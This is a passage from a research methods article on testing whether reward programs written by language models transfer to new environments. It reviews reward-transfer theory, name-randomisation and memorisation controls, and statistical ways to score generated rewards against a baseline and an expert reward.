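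E[R₂(*s*, *a*, S′)] = L(*s*, *a*), with S′ drawn from τ₂(*s*, *a*),

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. In other words, one can choose the target's average payoffs at will in all those places and still find a reward that gives them while matching R₁ in the source.

The proof requires solving two equations. Let *u* be the reward for bin *x* and *v* the reward for bin *y*. To match reward 1 in the source, 0.5*u* + 0.5*v* must equal 1. When everything lands in *y*, the chute is worth *v*, so *v* must equal L and *u* must equal 2 − L. Choosing L = 0 gives a reward of 2 for *x* and 0 for *y*. Choosing L = −100 gives 102 for *x* and −100 for *y*, and the original chute is still worth 1. In general, the two equations have a solution because any two different probability distributions are linearly independent.

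Skalse and Abate's Theorem 52 expresses the consequence for someone who infers a reward from observations. Let *f* be what the learner observes in the source, such as the optimal policy, as a function of the true reward. If *f* does not change under S′-redistribution with τ₁, and τ₁ ≠ τ₂, then

Am(*f*) ⋠ OPT(τ₂, γ).

Am(*f*) groups rewards that produce the same observation, and OPT(τ₂, γ) groups rewards that have the same optimal policies in the target. The crossed-out symbol means that rewards in the same group on the left may be in different groups on the right. So even with unlimited observation of the source, the learner can recover a reward whose optimal policies in the target are wrong. The condition on *f* holds for optimal policies and for two standard models of experts who sometimes choose worse actions. The recovered reward can be as far from the true one as a common measure of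 distance between rewards allows.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around. In the source, the floor is slippery, and an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. In the target, it moves exactly as it intends. The following rewards produce the effect they describe. The first pays 1 for any move to the right, diagonal or not, and −1 for any move to the left. The second pays −1 for a move directly right and 2 for either right diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. In the source, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards. In the target, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

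These results show that transfer can't be guaranteed, but they give little indication of how often it fails. Both theorems apply even if the environments differ only slightly, but only an extreme reward makes a slight difference matter much. If the new chute leads to *x* 49% of the time instead of 50%, a reward that matches reward 1 in the source and makes the chute worthless in the target has to assign 51 to *x* and −49 to *y*. Few people would write that reward, and a learning method that prefers simple rewards would probably not produce it. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as essentially worst-case and outline a version in which the true reward is probably simple and the learner favours simple rewards.

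Both theorems also require rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. If a reward can depend only on the state and the action, the only S′-redistribution leaves it unchanged. Skalse and Abate warn that restricting rewards in this way helps only if the true reward has that form, and that transfer may still fail for other reasons. Reward programs commonly check the outcome, such as whether the door is now open, so the restriction is of limited use here.

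The problem is worse when the environments are far apart. Skalse and colleagues note that if the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the learned reward in the target depends mostly on the learning method's built-in biases. This applies to anyone who uses a warehouse reward in a new kind of domain.

### When several source environments help

Using more than one source environment can remove much of this ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies experts who act under different dynamics but share one reward, which depends only on the state and the action. These experts choose better actions more often but still somewhat randomly, so how often they pick an action shows how much better it is than the others.

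A single expert's policy then reveals the reward only up to shaping with the source's dynamics built in, the kind that Fu and colleagues warn about. With two experts, a candidate reward has to fit both, and under the right conditions the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward, which changes nothing. For unrestricted rewards, earlier work by Rolland and colleagues gives the exact condition:

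rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states. Each of the two blocks is a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state. E selects the value of the current state, and P⁰ and P¹ average over the next state under the two sets of dynamics. The columns of each block span all the shaping rewards that one expert's behavior could not reveal. Together the blocks have 2|S| columns, and one is always redundant because neither expert's behavior can reveal a constant reward. The condition therefore requires that the two sets of unrevealed rewards have only constants in common.

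It assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, though, and real learners have only a finite set of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much this matters with a small example that has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under the first dynamics, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. Under the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

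Suppose the learner recovers the opposite reward, which penalises state 1. The expert looks perfectly optimal for this wrong reward under the first dynamics, where actions make no difference, and nearly optimal under the second, where they make almost none. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But under new dynamics that let the agent choose whether to stay in state 1, a policy trained on the recovered reward tends to leave it, even though the expert wanted to be there.

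Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the two dynamics are, an angle θ between the two sets of hidden shaping rewards. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, the loss under any new dynamics is at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. For small angles, halving θ roughly quadruples the bound. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the source's. The constants tend to make the bounds loose, so these are mainly results about what helps and not estimates of actual losses.

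They tested the idea in a grid with wind, with one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind. They then used the recovered reward to train policies in a south wind, and in a windless grid where the actions' effects were swapped. Transfer improved as the wind grew stronger and the two experts' environments became more different.

This suggests developing objectives in several source environments with clearly different dynamics. However, extra sources help a search based on task scores less than the theory might suggest, because the theory relies on the experts' randomness. For example, a second chute that leads to *x* 90% of the time would be worth 1.8 under reward 2 and 1 under reward 1, so a somewhat random expert would use it more often under reward 2. A fully trained robot would use it every time under both rewards, so the task scores would still be equal. Task scores could distinguish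 the two rewards only in a source where they lead to different behaviour, such as one with a chute that rarely leads to *x*.

### The terrain nobody mentioned

A reward can also fail because the target environment contains something the source did not. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The terrain the designer has in mind has no lava, so the reward leaves it out. When the robot meets lava on the way to the gold, it drives through it.

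The reward was correct for everything the designer considered. A lava penalty of zero and one of a thousand would have produced the same behaviour in training, so testing there could not have revealed the omission.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

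P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training),

where β here stands for how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that make lava harmless and rewards that make it disastrous explain the designer's choice equally well, so the robot stays uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner goes around it. The same caution would also keep the robot off a new terrain that was perfectly safe.

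Like the designer's reward, the sentence "reach the gold, and prefer dirt to grass" leaves out lava. A language model that reads the target environment's code can fill this gap with information about lava from elsewhere. Because a frozen program can't do this, its failure in the target environment is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the sentence.

### What a search by score can and cannot select

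None of these papers examines reward programs written by language models, so applying their results to the loop from sentence to reward is an inference.

A search like Eureka's picks reward programs by a task score that depends only on the policy each reward trains. If training finds the best policy, reward 1 and reward 2 produce the same policy with the original chute, so they get the same score. The search therefore cannot use source scores to choose between them, however many candidates it tries and however carefully the score was designed.

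In real training, a policy may learn more slowly from reward 2, because it gives either 2 or 0, which is a noisier signal than reward 1's steady 1. That could give reward 1 a small advantage in the search, but because of the noise rather than the task itself. The loop may also use other information, such as Eureka's record of reward components, which could give the model a hint even though the ranking ignores it.

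The task sentence can distinguish between the two rewards when the score can't. "Get every parcel into a bin" gives no reason to reward one bin twice as much, so a model that works from the sentence has reason to write reward 1. We can't tell from the source environment whether the model used the sentence this way, but we might be able to in a target environment where the chute always leads to *y*. This is the main reason transfer tests are relevant to the claim about understanding.

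The same blind spot can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose the model first drafts reward 1 and later drafts reward 2. Their scores are nearly tied, and the search keeps reward 2 because it scored slightly higher by luck. When reward 2 then fails in the target, the cause is that the search overfitted to the source, but it looks as if the model never understood that either bin would do. This kind of overfitting is one of the causes to investigate after any failed transfer.

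### The check before the test

An expert-written reward should therefore pass the transfer test before a generated reward is tested. When the test is of a frozen reward program, an expert who has seen both environments writes a single reward for both. The experimenter uses it to train policies from scratch in each environment, with the same discount factor and training budget as in the planned test, and measures the task score. Good scores in both environments show that at least one reward can carry over, so if a generated program fails, a better one was possible.

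If the expert's reward fails in the target environment, the experimenter should first train for longer, in case the policies are only slow to learn. In a small simulated environment, they can instead compute the optimal policy exactly, so that insufficient training can't explain the failure. If the reward still fails, the problem may be its form. The slipping agent, for example, needed a reward that depended on what had happened earlier. The experimenter can then let everyone, including the model, use the necessary form, or choose another pair of environments.

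In a test of the task sentence, the expert can write a separate reward for each target, because the model will also do so. The check then shows only that someone can turn the sentence into a working reward for that target. In either case, the expert should not be one of the engineers who serve as the comparison, because those engineers have already seen how the target behaves.

A reward that ought to fail is also worth testing. The expert writes a counterpart to reward 2 that matches the good reward's score in the source but rewards the wrong thing, and the experimenter trains on it in the target. If it scores as well there as the good reward, the experimenter can't use that target to tell a right objective from a wrong one, and a generated program's success there would be very little evidence that its objective is right.

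## Separating grasp of the task from familiar names and remembered code

A generated reward can pass a well-chosen transfer test even if the model made little use of the task sentence. Public benchmarks come with source code, often including the rewards their designers wrote, and a model may have been trained on all of it, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Eureka removes existing reward code from what it shows the model, but the model may still have memorized that code in training. Ma and colleagues also printed some of Eureka's rewards in their paper, so later models may have been trained on those too.

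Names can reveal the objective even in an unpublished environment. If the code has variables called "key" and "door", a model can write a decent reward from those two words without reading the rules that connect them.

An experimenter can test Su and colleagues' claim that the model works from understanding by changing the names, the rules and the sentence one at a time and seeing how the generated reward changes.

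### Crossing names with rules

Suppose an agent in a small grid world has to reach an exit behind a locked door, and the door opens if the agent has the key. A standard reward function gives the agent points for picking up the key, approaching the door and reaching the exit.

The experimenter can replace the names with neutral ones, calling the key *q*, the door *m* and the exit *z*. The experimenter can also change the rules so that the door starts open and shuts permanently when the agent picks up the key. The agent should then walk past the key, but the stock reward function rewards it for locking itself out. Applying neither change, either one alone, or both gives four versions of the environment. The model receives the complete rules in every version.

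The predictions depend on how the model writes rewards. It may reproduce a reward from its training data (*recall*), build one from what keys and doors usually do (*reliance on names*), or read the rules and write one that fits them (*use of stated rules*).

| Version | Recall | Reliance on names | Use of stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names, usual rules | Good | Good | Good |
| Neutral names, usual rules | Good only if the model recognises the environment by its structure | Poor | Good |
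| Familiar names, altered rules | Poor, with a bonus for the key | Poor, with a bonus for the key | Good |
| Neutral names, altered rules | Poor, with a bonus for *q* if the model recognises the structure | Poor, with no typical error | Good |

An ordinary benchmark result belongs in the top row, where all three hypotheses predict the same thing.

Real models probably do some of each, so the sizes of the drops matter. Suppose a model's rewards reach 90% of an expert's score in the original version, 85% with neutral names, 30% with altered rules, and 80% with both changes. Altering the rules then lowers the score by 60 points with familiar names but only 5 with neutral ones. The model can evidently handle the altered rules, so the familiar names probably caused the failure. If the score with both changes were also 30%, the names would not explain the drop, and the model might have recognised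 the structure and recalled the standard reward despite the neutral names.

These figures are relative to an expert's score because an altered rule may make the task harder for everyone. The experimenter should also train an agent on the stock reward under the altered rule. If a large reward for reaching the exit teaches the agent to ignore the key, a reward recalled from memory would pass the test, and the experimenter needs a different rule.

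In this design, recalling a published reward and relying on familiar names would produce similar results. A new environment with familiar names and the usual rules helps separate the two, because it has no published reward to recall. RF-Agent, another reward-writing system, was tested on newly invented tasks.

### What renaming does to planning

Planning researchers have used renaming for several years. In their tests, a model receives a formal description of some actions, a starting situation and a goal, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the task is to restack blocks. *Mystery Blocksworld* keeps the puzzle but gives its actions and properties meaningless or deceptive names. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), the aim is to see whether models use common-sense knowledge to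 plan and how much worse they perform without it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a version in which "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3", and the prompt doesn't mention the change.

Early language models failed almost completely on such puzzles, but the best recent ones do not. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains and replaced every action, property and object name with a random string. A validation program checked each system's plans. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, including newer models that the researchers added in 2026.

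| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

A classical planner searches using formal rules, regardless of what the words mean, so renaming doesn't affect it. After renaming, GPT-5 solved about 26% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) similarly reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro still performed well on disguised versions of planning problems. Studies of older models may therefore overstate how much current ones depend on names.

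The results are less consistent for a small model trained specifically to plan. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on examples from ten planning domains. On new problems from the same domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid. When they trained and tested another copy on problems that used arbitrary symbols as names, with new symbols for each problem, the rate fell to 71.4%. In a domain called Maintenance it fell from 98% to 0%, while in Blocksworld it rose from 90% to 100%.

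It isn't clear what caused the overall drop because, as Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge, the new symbols both removed the names' meaning and stopped any name from recurring across problems. The rise in Blocksworld may be noise, since the original model's score there went from 96% to 50% and then 90% over three rounds of training. Neither copy solved any of the 500 problems from two new domains. The original copy still had meaningful names there, so its good scores in familiar domains didn't reflect a general ability to plan.

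### Names also carry information

The main objection to renaming tests is that names give a careful reader real information about the task. Suppose an engineer must write a reward for "open the cabinet door", but the code contains only a variable *m* with values from 0 to 1. The engineer can't tell whether *m* describes the door, or whether 1 means open or shut. A wrong guess from a model here doesn't show that it processes the task superficially.

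Renaming is a bigger problem for reward writing than for planning. A planning file defines the goal and the effects of every action in the same symbols, so renaming them removes nothing a planner needs. A reward has to express what someone wants, and the names may be the only part of the code that indicates what that is.

How much renaming affects a code model depends on whether its answer requires information from the original names. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the variable, function and class names in Python code and compared models' summaries of the original and renamed versions. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line. Its average score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o itself. On solutions to programming contests,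 which mostly have very short variable names, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. A summary has to explain what code is for, and the names in the Minesweeper program revealed much of that, so a human reader would probably do worse without them too.

Predicting a program's output is a fairer test, because renaming doesn't change the output. Le and colleagues tested this on 37 complex classes and 96 contest solutions. When they replaced names with plain placeholders such as "var1", GPT-4o's accuracy on the classes fell from 76.6% to 70.2%, but Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model, improved from 81.1% to 83.4%. On the contest solutions, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 65.3%. The renamed code still contained everything needed to predict the output, so these drops are better evidence that models depend on names in ways they shouldn't.

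A result from equation discovery is harder to interpret. In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, data from 63 systems that change over time and had it improve its best equation over 100 rounds. The model recovered 17 equations exactly. When they removed the systems' names and domain terms and labelled the variables *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on, it recovered only 2. They attribute the difference largely to recall, which is plausible because many of the equations are well known. But a scientist who knew that two variables counted predators and prey might sensibly try a term for encounters between them without remembering any equation. The experiment doesn't separate this legitimate use of names from recall.

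The remedy is to define every neutral name in the prompt. For the original grid world, a definition might read, "*m* is a barrier between two rooms. The agent can cross it only while carrying *q*." The definition should describe how the object works under the current rules and avoid the familiar word, because "*m* is a door" could lead the model to recall the stock solution. The task sentence should use the same neutral names.

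Running the neutral version with and without definitions shows how much of the drop came from missing information. Any remaining gap between the neutral and familiar versions may come from familiarity or from the labels themselves. The experimenter can also give the renamed files and definitions to engineers who haven't seen the originals. If they also write worse rewards than engineers given the original names, the definitions probably leave something out.

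### When the labels cause the failure

Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, show that the choice of labels can itself cause a failure. They built a game in which a model has to open a set of locked doors with a limited number of actions. Searching the doors turns up keys and shards, and two particular shards combine into a machine that supplies any missing key. To stop models from using what they knew about similar games, they gave the objects new random labels in every episode. They compared three kinds of label, using Claude Opus for 40 episodes with each:

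| Labels | Example | Episodes solved | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 | The model invented game rules |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 | The model lost track of its items |
| Single letters | k | 26 | None reported |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the model responded by inventing details of such a game. In one episode it invented a hint about fusing three things into a "masterglyph", then a "wardbane" for destroying a magical barrier. None of this existed in the actual game. The model still solved almost as many episodes as it did with single letters, so the problem hardly shows in the scores, and an experimenter has to read the transcripts to notice it.

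The random strings had a much clearer effect on the score. The model scored 0 out of 40 with them but solved most episodes when the labels were easy to copy, so the zero alone doesn't show that it completely failed to grasp the game.

Something similar may explain part of the drops that Le and colleagues found. They tried four kinds of replacement names for output prediction. Averaged over their four models, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

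| Replacement names | Complex classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders such as "var1" | 4 | 7 |
| Strings that look alike | 9 | 14 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 2 | 9 |
| Names that describe the wrong behaviour | 4 | 3 |

The look-alike strings did far more harm than the misleading names, perhaps because the models had trouble telling the strings apart. This suggests that the models did not rely mainly on what names mean, since the misleading names should then have done the most harm.

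Formatting can matter as much as names. In another version of their experiment, Belcamino and colleagues kept the names but removed time stamps and brackets from the plans. The share of valid plans fell to 72.2%, almost the same as with arbitrary symbols, and in Blocksworld it fell from 90% to 4%. A drop of about ten points in this model can therefore come from changes other than renaming.

Single letters, randomly reassigned for each run, are a sensible default for labels in reward writing. A reward program that uses a nonexistent variable will usually crash, but one based on an invented rule may run without error, so someone should compare the model's stated interpretation of each label with the actual rules.

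### Looking for recall directly

Renaming doesn't always hide a well-known problem. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in eight planning domains with a random string, then read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. The model consistently recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and never recognised the other four. In each group, it solved seven fewer tasks than it did with ordinary names, so recognition doesn't seem to explain why it did so well after renaming.

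Disguising the problem itself can be more effective. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a mathematical function by trying one point after another. The study used five standard test functions, each in its usual form and in a disguised form with the axes reordered, flipped and stretched and the values rescaled.

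Anthropic's Opus 5 found the exact optimum of the Ackley function in all five runs with the usual form. In the disguised form, its best value fell short of the optimum by 0.35 on average. A classical optimiser fell short by 3.41 in the usual form and 3.48 in the disguised one, so the disguise apparently didn't make the problem much harder in general. The models sometimes named the function in their reasoning. In the usual form, their results tended to improve by several orders of magnitude around the time they named it, while improvement was slower in the disguised form.

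Recall probably explains much of the perfect score, although Ackley's best point is also a natural guess because it is at the exact centre of the usual search range. But Opus 5 still did about ten times better than the classical optimiser on the disguised function, so remembering the standard problem clearly wasn't its only advantage.

Another approach is to compare how well models cope with damaged instructions for old and new problems. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 20 old programming problems from the website LeetCode and 20 that appeared there after the models were released. They added typing errors, deleted words or cut off the text, in ten steps of increasing severity. At a severity of 0.3, the models lost 5% of their original score on the old problems and 49% on the new ones. Their score had fallen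 by half at a severity of 0.70 on the old problems and 0.29 on the new ones.

Above level 0.7, the models solved none of the new problems in 900 attempts, but they solved old ones 122 times. All five models could solve one old problem from only the words "Given a signed 32-bit integ". These results strongly suggest recall, because the remaining text often didn't contain enough information for a solution. The slower decline on old problems at low levels is weaker evidence, because the models solved more of these problems even with clean text, so they may also have been easier to reconstruct.

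The simplest test for reward writing is to delete the task sentence. If the model still writes a good reward, it must have taken the objective from the environment's code or from memory. Comparing its results on an old benchmark and a newly written environment would then help separate these two sources.

In a more targeted check, Le and colleagues gave programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model returned the output for the old input. They excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, so matches were unlikely to be coincidences. On the contest solutions, Llama 4 Maverick returned nine old answers with the original names, five with look-alike strings, and three with misleading names. Such matches are better evidence of recall than a drop in accuracy, because they point to the probable source of the wrong answer.

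A similar check for rewards would change a number that the reward depends on. If a benchmark's code counts a door as open at a distance of 0.5, the experimenter can change this to 0.3 and see whether the generated program still uses 0.5. The original number should be unusual if possible, since many programmers would choose 0.5 independently.

### Changing the sentence

If a model grasps the task, its programs should depend on the sentence's meaning and not on its wording. In a *paraphrase test*, the experimenter replaces "cover the area without duplicating work" with, say, "visit every part of the area, and don't repeat what a teammate has done". People who don't know the purpose of the test should first confirm that both sentences ask for the same thing. The model then writes several programs from each sentence, because its programs vary even when the prompt doesn't change. The model fails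 only if programs from different sentences differ more than programs from the same sentence do.

A model that ignores the sentence will also pass a paraphrase test. The experimenter therefore needs a second test that reverses the goal by changing one word, such as "open the cabinet door" to "close the cabinet door". In Su and colleagues' coverage sentence, "minimizing redundancy" can become "maximizing redundancy", which is a sensible goal for a sensor network that has to keep working when some sensors fail. If the model writes the same reward as before, it has taken the objective from somewhere other than the sentence.

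The task score also has to be reversed. The comparison should use first drafts, because searching for drafts with higher scores can hide a misreading of the sentence.

Sendyka and colleagues tried something close to a reversal by writing problems that resembled famous ones but asked for something else. One famous problem asks for the single median of two sorted arrays, which is the middle value of all their numbers combined. The new version asked for the median of each array separately and didn't say the arrays were sorted. All five models wrote code for the famous problem.

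In another problem from Sendyka and colleagues, models had to determine which of two sorted arrays had more elements. All five models solved it with clean text, but when the text was damaged, none did, and three solved the median problem instead. These are only a few handmade examples, and in the first one the models may have taken the unfamiliar wording for a mistake. They still show why a reversal test should use a famous task as well as a new one, since models should be most likely to reuse a remembered solution on the famous task.

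### Applying the controls to reward writing

The numerical results above come from studies of planning, summarising and running code, programming puzzles, equation discovery, numerical optimisation and a game. None of these studies tested reward writing or used the complete two-by-two design. They support the controls as methods, but they can't show how much a reward writer like Eureka depends on names or memory.

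The dependence could be greater in reward writing, because the names often indicate what people want. It could also matter less in practice, because a search can make up for a poor first draft. In equation discovery, a possible parallel, the full LLM-ACES system combines a language model with a conventional search and collects new data as it goes. With the same Qwen model and the same anonymous labels, it found the correct form for 69.2% of the equations on average. This measure ignores the exact numerical constants and isn't directly comparable with the 2 exact recoveries out of 63, but the search clearly recovered much that the model couldn't find alone.

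An experimenter should run the controls on first drafts and then again with the full refinement loop. The first drafts show how much the model depends on familiar names, and the full loop shows whether this dependence affects the final reward.

Renaming adds little work. A script can replace the names before the code goes to the model and restore them in the finished program, so every reward trains a policy in the same simulator. The script also has to replace names in comments, help text and error messages, because a single leftover "door" could give the model the cue the test is meant to remove.

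## Running the test and scoring transfer

Once the experimenter has chosen the sentence, the environments and the controls, the test is mostly repetition, because a language model writes different code each time it receives the same prompt, and a learning algorithm trains a different policy each time it receives the same code. One program and one policy per environment would therefore be very weak evidence, whatever the score.

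### What to run in each environment

For a test of the task sentence, the experimenter does the following in the source and in every target:

1. Sample several reward programs, say ten, in separate sessions with an identical prompt. Save all of them, because the same request may not produce them again. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that its model provider was not deterministic even with a fixed random seed.
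2. Train several policies from scratch on each program, say five, with the same list of random seeds for every program. A seed sets the policy's starting weights and the chance events in the simulator.
3. Measure each policy's task score over many episodes and average them into one number per policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the same training budget, for the bare task reward and for the rewards that the engineers wrote. These give the floor and the expert baseline.

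For a test of a frozen program, the experimenter does step 1 only in the source.

With four domains, the model's programs require 200 training runs, and the floor and three engineers add another 80. Su and colleagues' estimate of 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours would allow roughly two to three and a half GPU-hours per run.

Some programs will crash, and the experimenter needs a rule for them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues let a model retry up to three times with the error message. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models they tested, still had 29 revisions rejected before it produced valid code. If the experimenter replaces every crashed program without reporting it, the results describe only the programs that ran. A reasonable rule is to allow a fixed number of retries and then give a failed draft the floor score, since a user without a working program would have only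 the bare task reward.

### Scoring against a floor and an expert

Su and colleagues' pass mark, 80% of a domain-specific baseline, ignores how well an agent would do without any help from the generated reward. A fairer measure is the *recovered share*, which is how much of the expert's improvement over the floor the generated reward achieves:

recovered share = (generated − floor) / (expert − floor).

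The numbers in this table are invented, with task scores from 0 to 100:

| Domain | Floor | Expert | Generated | Generated ÷ expert | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (source) | 20 | 80 | 77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Patrol | 30 | 70 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Sensors | 60 | 75 | 61 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Traffic | 40 | 65 | 35 | 0.54 | −0.20 |

The sensor network passes the 80% rule, although the generated reward gained only one point out of a possible fifteen. The bare task reward already reaches exactly 80% of the expert's score there, so almost any program that didn't lower the score would pass. In traffic, the agents would have done better without the generated reward, even though the ratio is 0.54. Averaged over the three targets, the ratio is 0.75 and the recovered share is 0.23. Both averages are poor summaries because the objective worked in one target and did nothing useful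 in the other two.

The recovered share makes sense only if the expert's reward clearly beats the floor, which doesn't always happen. In LavaGap, a small grid world with lava to avoid, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the bare task reward, 63.1% with a hand-written reward and 38.2% with rewards that a model wrote in one attempt. The formula gives (38.2 − 64.4) / (63.1 − 64.4), or about 20, which would make the generated rewards look twenty times as good as the expert's even though they were the worst of the three.

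A small gap between the expert and the floor also makes the recovered share noisier. If each score in the invented table has a standard error of 2 points, the recovered share has a standard error of about 0.05 in the warehouse and 0.18 in the sensor network, where the expert is only 15 points above the floor. The experimenter should set a minimum gap in advance and, for any domain that falls short of it, either leave the domain out or use a harder version of the task.

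### Where the variation comes from

If the ten programs in a target get very different scores, the model may be writing rewards of uneven quality, or training may be unreliable even with a good reward. Wang and colleagues separate these with the law of total variance. With *f* for the reward program and *J* for the task score of a policy trained on it,

Var(*J*) = Var(E[*J* | *f*]) + E[Var(*J* | *f*)].

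The first term is the variance between the programs' average scores, which comes from reward writing. The second is the average variance among policies trained on the same program, which comes from training.

Suppose two policies trained on program A score 70 and 74, and two trained on program B score 30 and 34. The programs' averages are 72 and 32, which have a variance of 400. The variance within each program is 4. These add up to 404, the variance of all four scores, so about 99% of the variation comes from which program the model happened to write.

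The split shows where to spend the computing budget. With *m* programs and *k* policies per program, the variance of the overall average is

(reward-writing variance) / *m* + (training variance) / (*mk*).

With the variances from the example, training 20 policies on a single program gives a standard error of 20 points. Training two policies on each of ten programs takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 6.3 points. Training many policies on the same program is therefore a poor use of training runs when reward writing varies this much, as it seems to in one of Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, where it accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance. Some repetition is still necessary, because with one policy per program the experimenter can't separate variation in reward writing from variation in training.

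Wang and colleagues first tried a shortcut. They trained one program with many seeds, then many programs with one seed, and compared the spreads. The result depended too much on the one program and the one seed they had picked. On two continuous-control tasks, the spread due to training came out at 276% and 440% of the total variance, although a real share cannot exceed 100%.

They then used a *crossed design*, training five programs with the same five seeds to make 25 policies per environment. If the scores are put in a grid with a row for each program and a column for each seed, differences between row averages come mainly from the programs, and differences between column averages come mainly from the seeds. The rest is noise or interaction, as when a program works only with some seeds. One policy per cell isn't enough to separate the two. On the same two control tasks, the estimated share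 of variance due to seeds fell to 23% and 30%, with more than half the variance left in the remainder. The intervals were very wide (0% to 81% for the one-legged robot Hopper), so a five-by-five grid gives only a rough estimate.

A transfer test should measure how much scores vary with the training seed and the data draw. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three draws of training data with eight training seeds in a different kind of agent training. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in every case, and most of the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs. The scores also fell into two clusters, one of which became visible only with the tenth seed.

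When programs' success rates fall into clusters, the average can be close to very few of them. In DoorKey-8×8, a grid world where the agent needs a key to reach its goal, Wang and colleagues' one-attempt rewards had an average success rate of 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, so most runs must have succeeded almost always or almost never. The experimenter should therefore also report what share of the programs reached the pass mark.

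### What the best of ten hides

Papers on reward writing often report the best program from several searches. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports both the best and the average, and the two lead to opposite conclusions.

Their system, LEARN-Opt, works from a description of the environment in plain language, without its source code. It also writes its own measures of success and uses them to choose between candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete searches per task with LEARN-Opt and ten with a newer version of Eureka, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano for both. They trained five policies on the final program from each search, one with the seed used during the search and four with new seeds. The table shows the results with new seeds, measured by the researchers' own task scores:

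| Task and measure | Default reward | LEARN-Opt average | LEARN-Opt best | Eureka average | Eureka best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 4.52 |
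| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

With each system, the average result was worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks, but the best of ten results beat the default on four. The averages were poor even though every program in them was already the best found in a search with five rounds of eight candidates. The small model probably explains part of this. Cardenoso and Caarls got similar averages with several other models, but these were mostly small or inexpensive too, so the failure rate may be much lower with the strongest models of 2026.

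Reporting only the best of ten programs hides how often the model fails. If one program in five works, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so a model that usually misreads the sentence can look almost as good as one that never does. In DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues generated three programs, tried each in a short training run and kept the best. This raised the success rate from 58.3% to 92.3%, close to the 93% chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds when each works 58.3% of the time.

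Luck also inflates the winner's score. Suppose ten programs are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be nearly 8 points above the programs' true quality. Cardenoso and Caarls chose their best programs using the same four scores they reported, so the "best" columns are probably somewhat too favourable. Retraining the winner with fresh seeds removes this bias.

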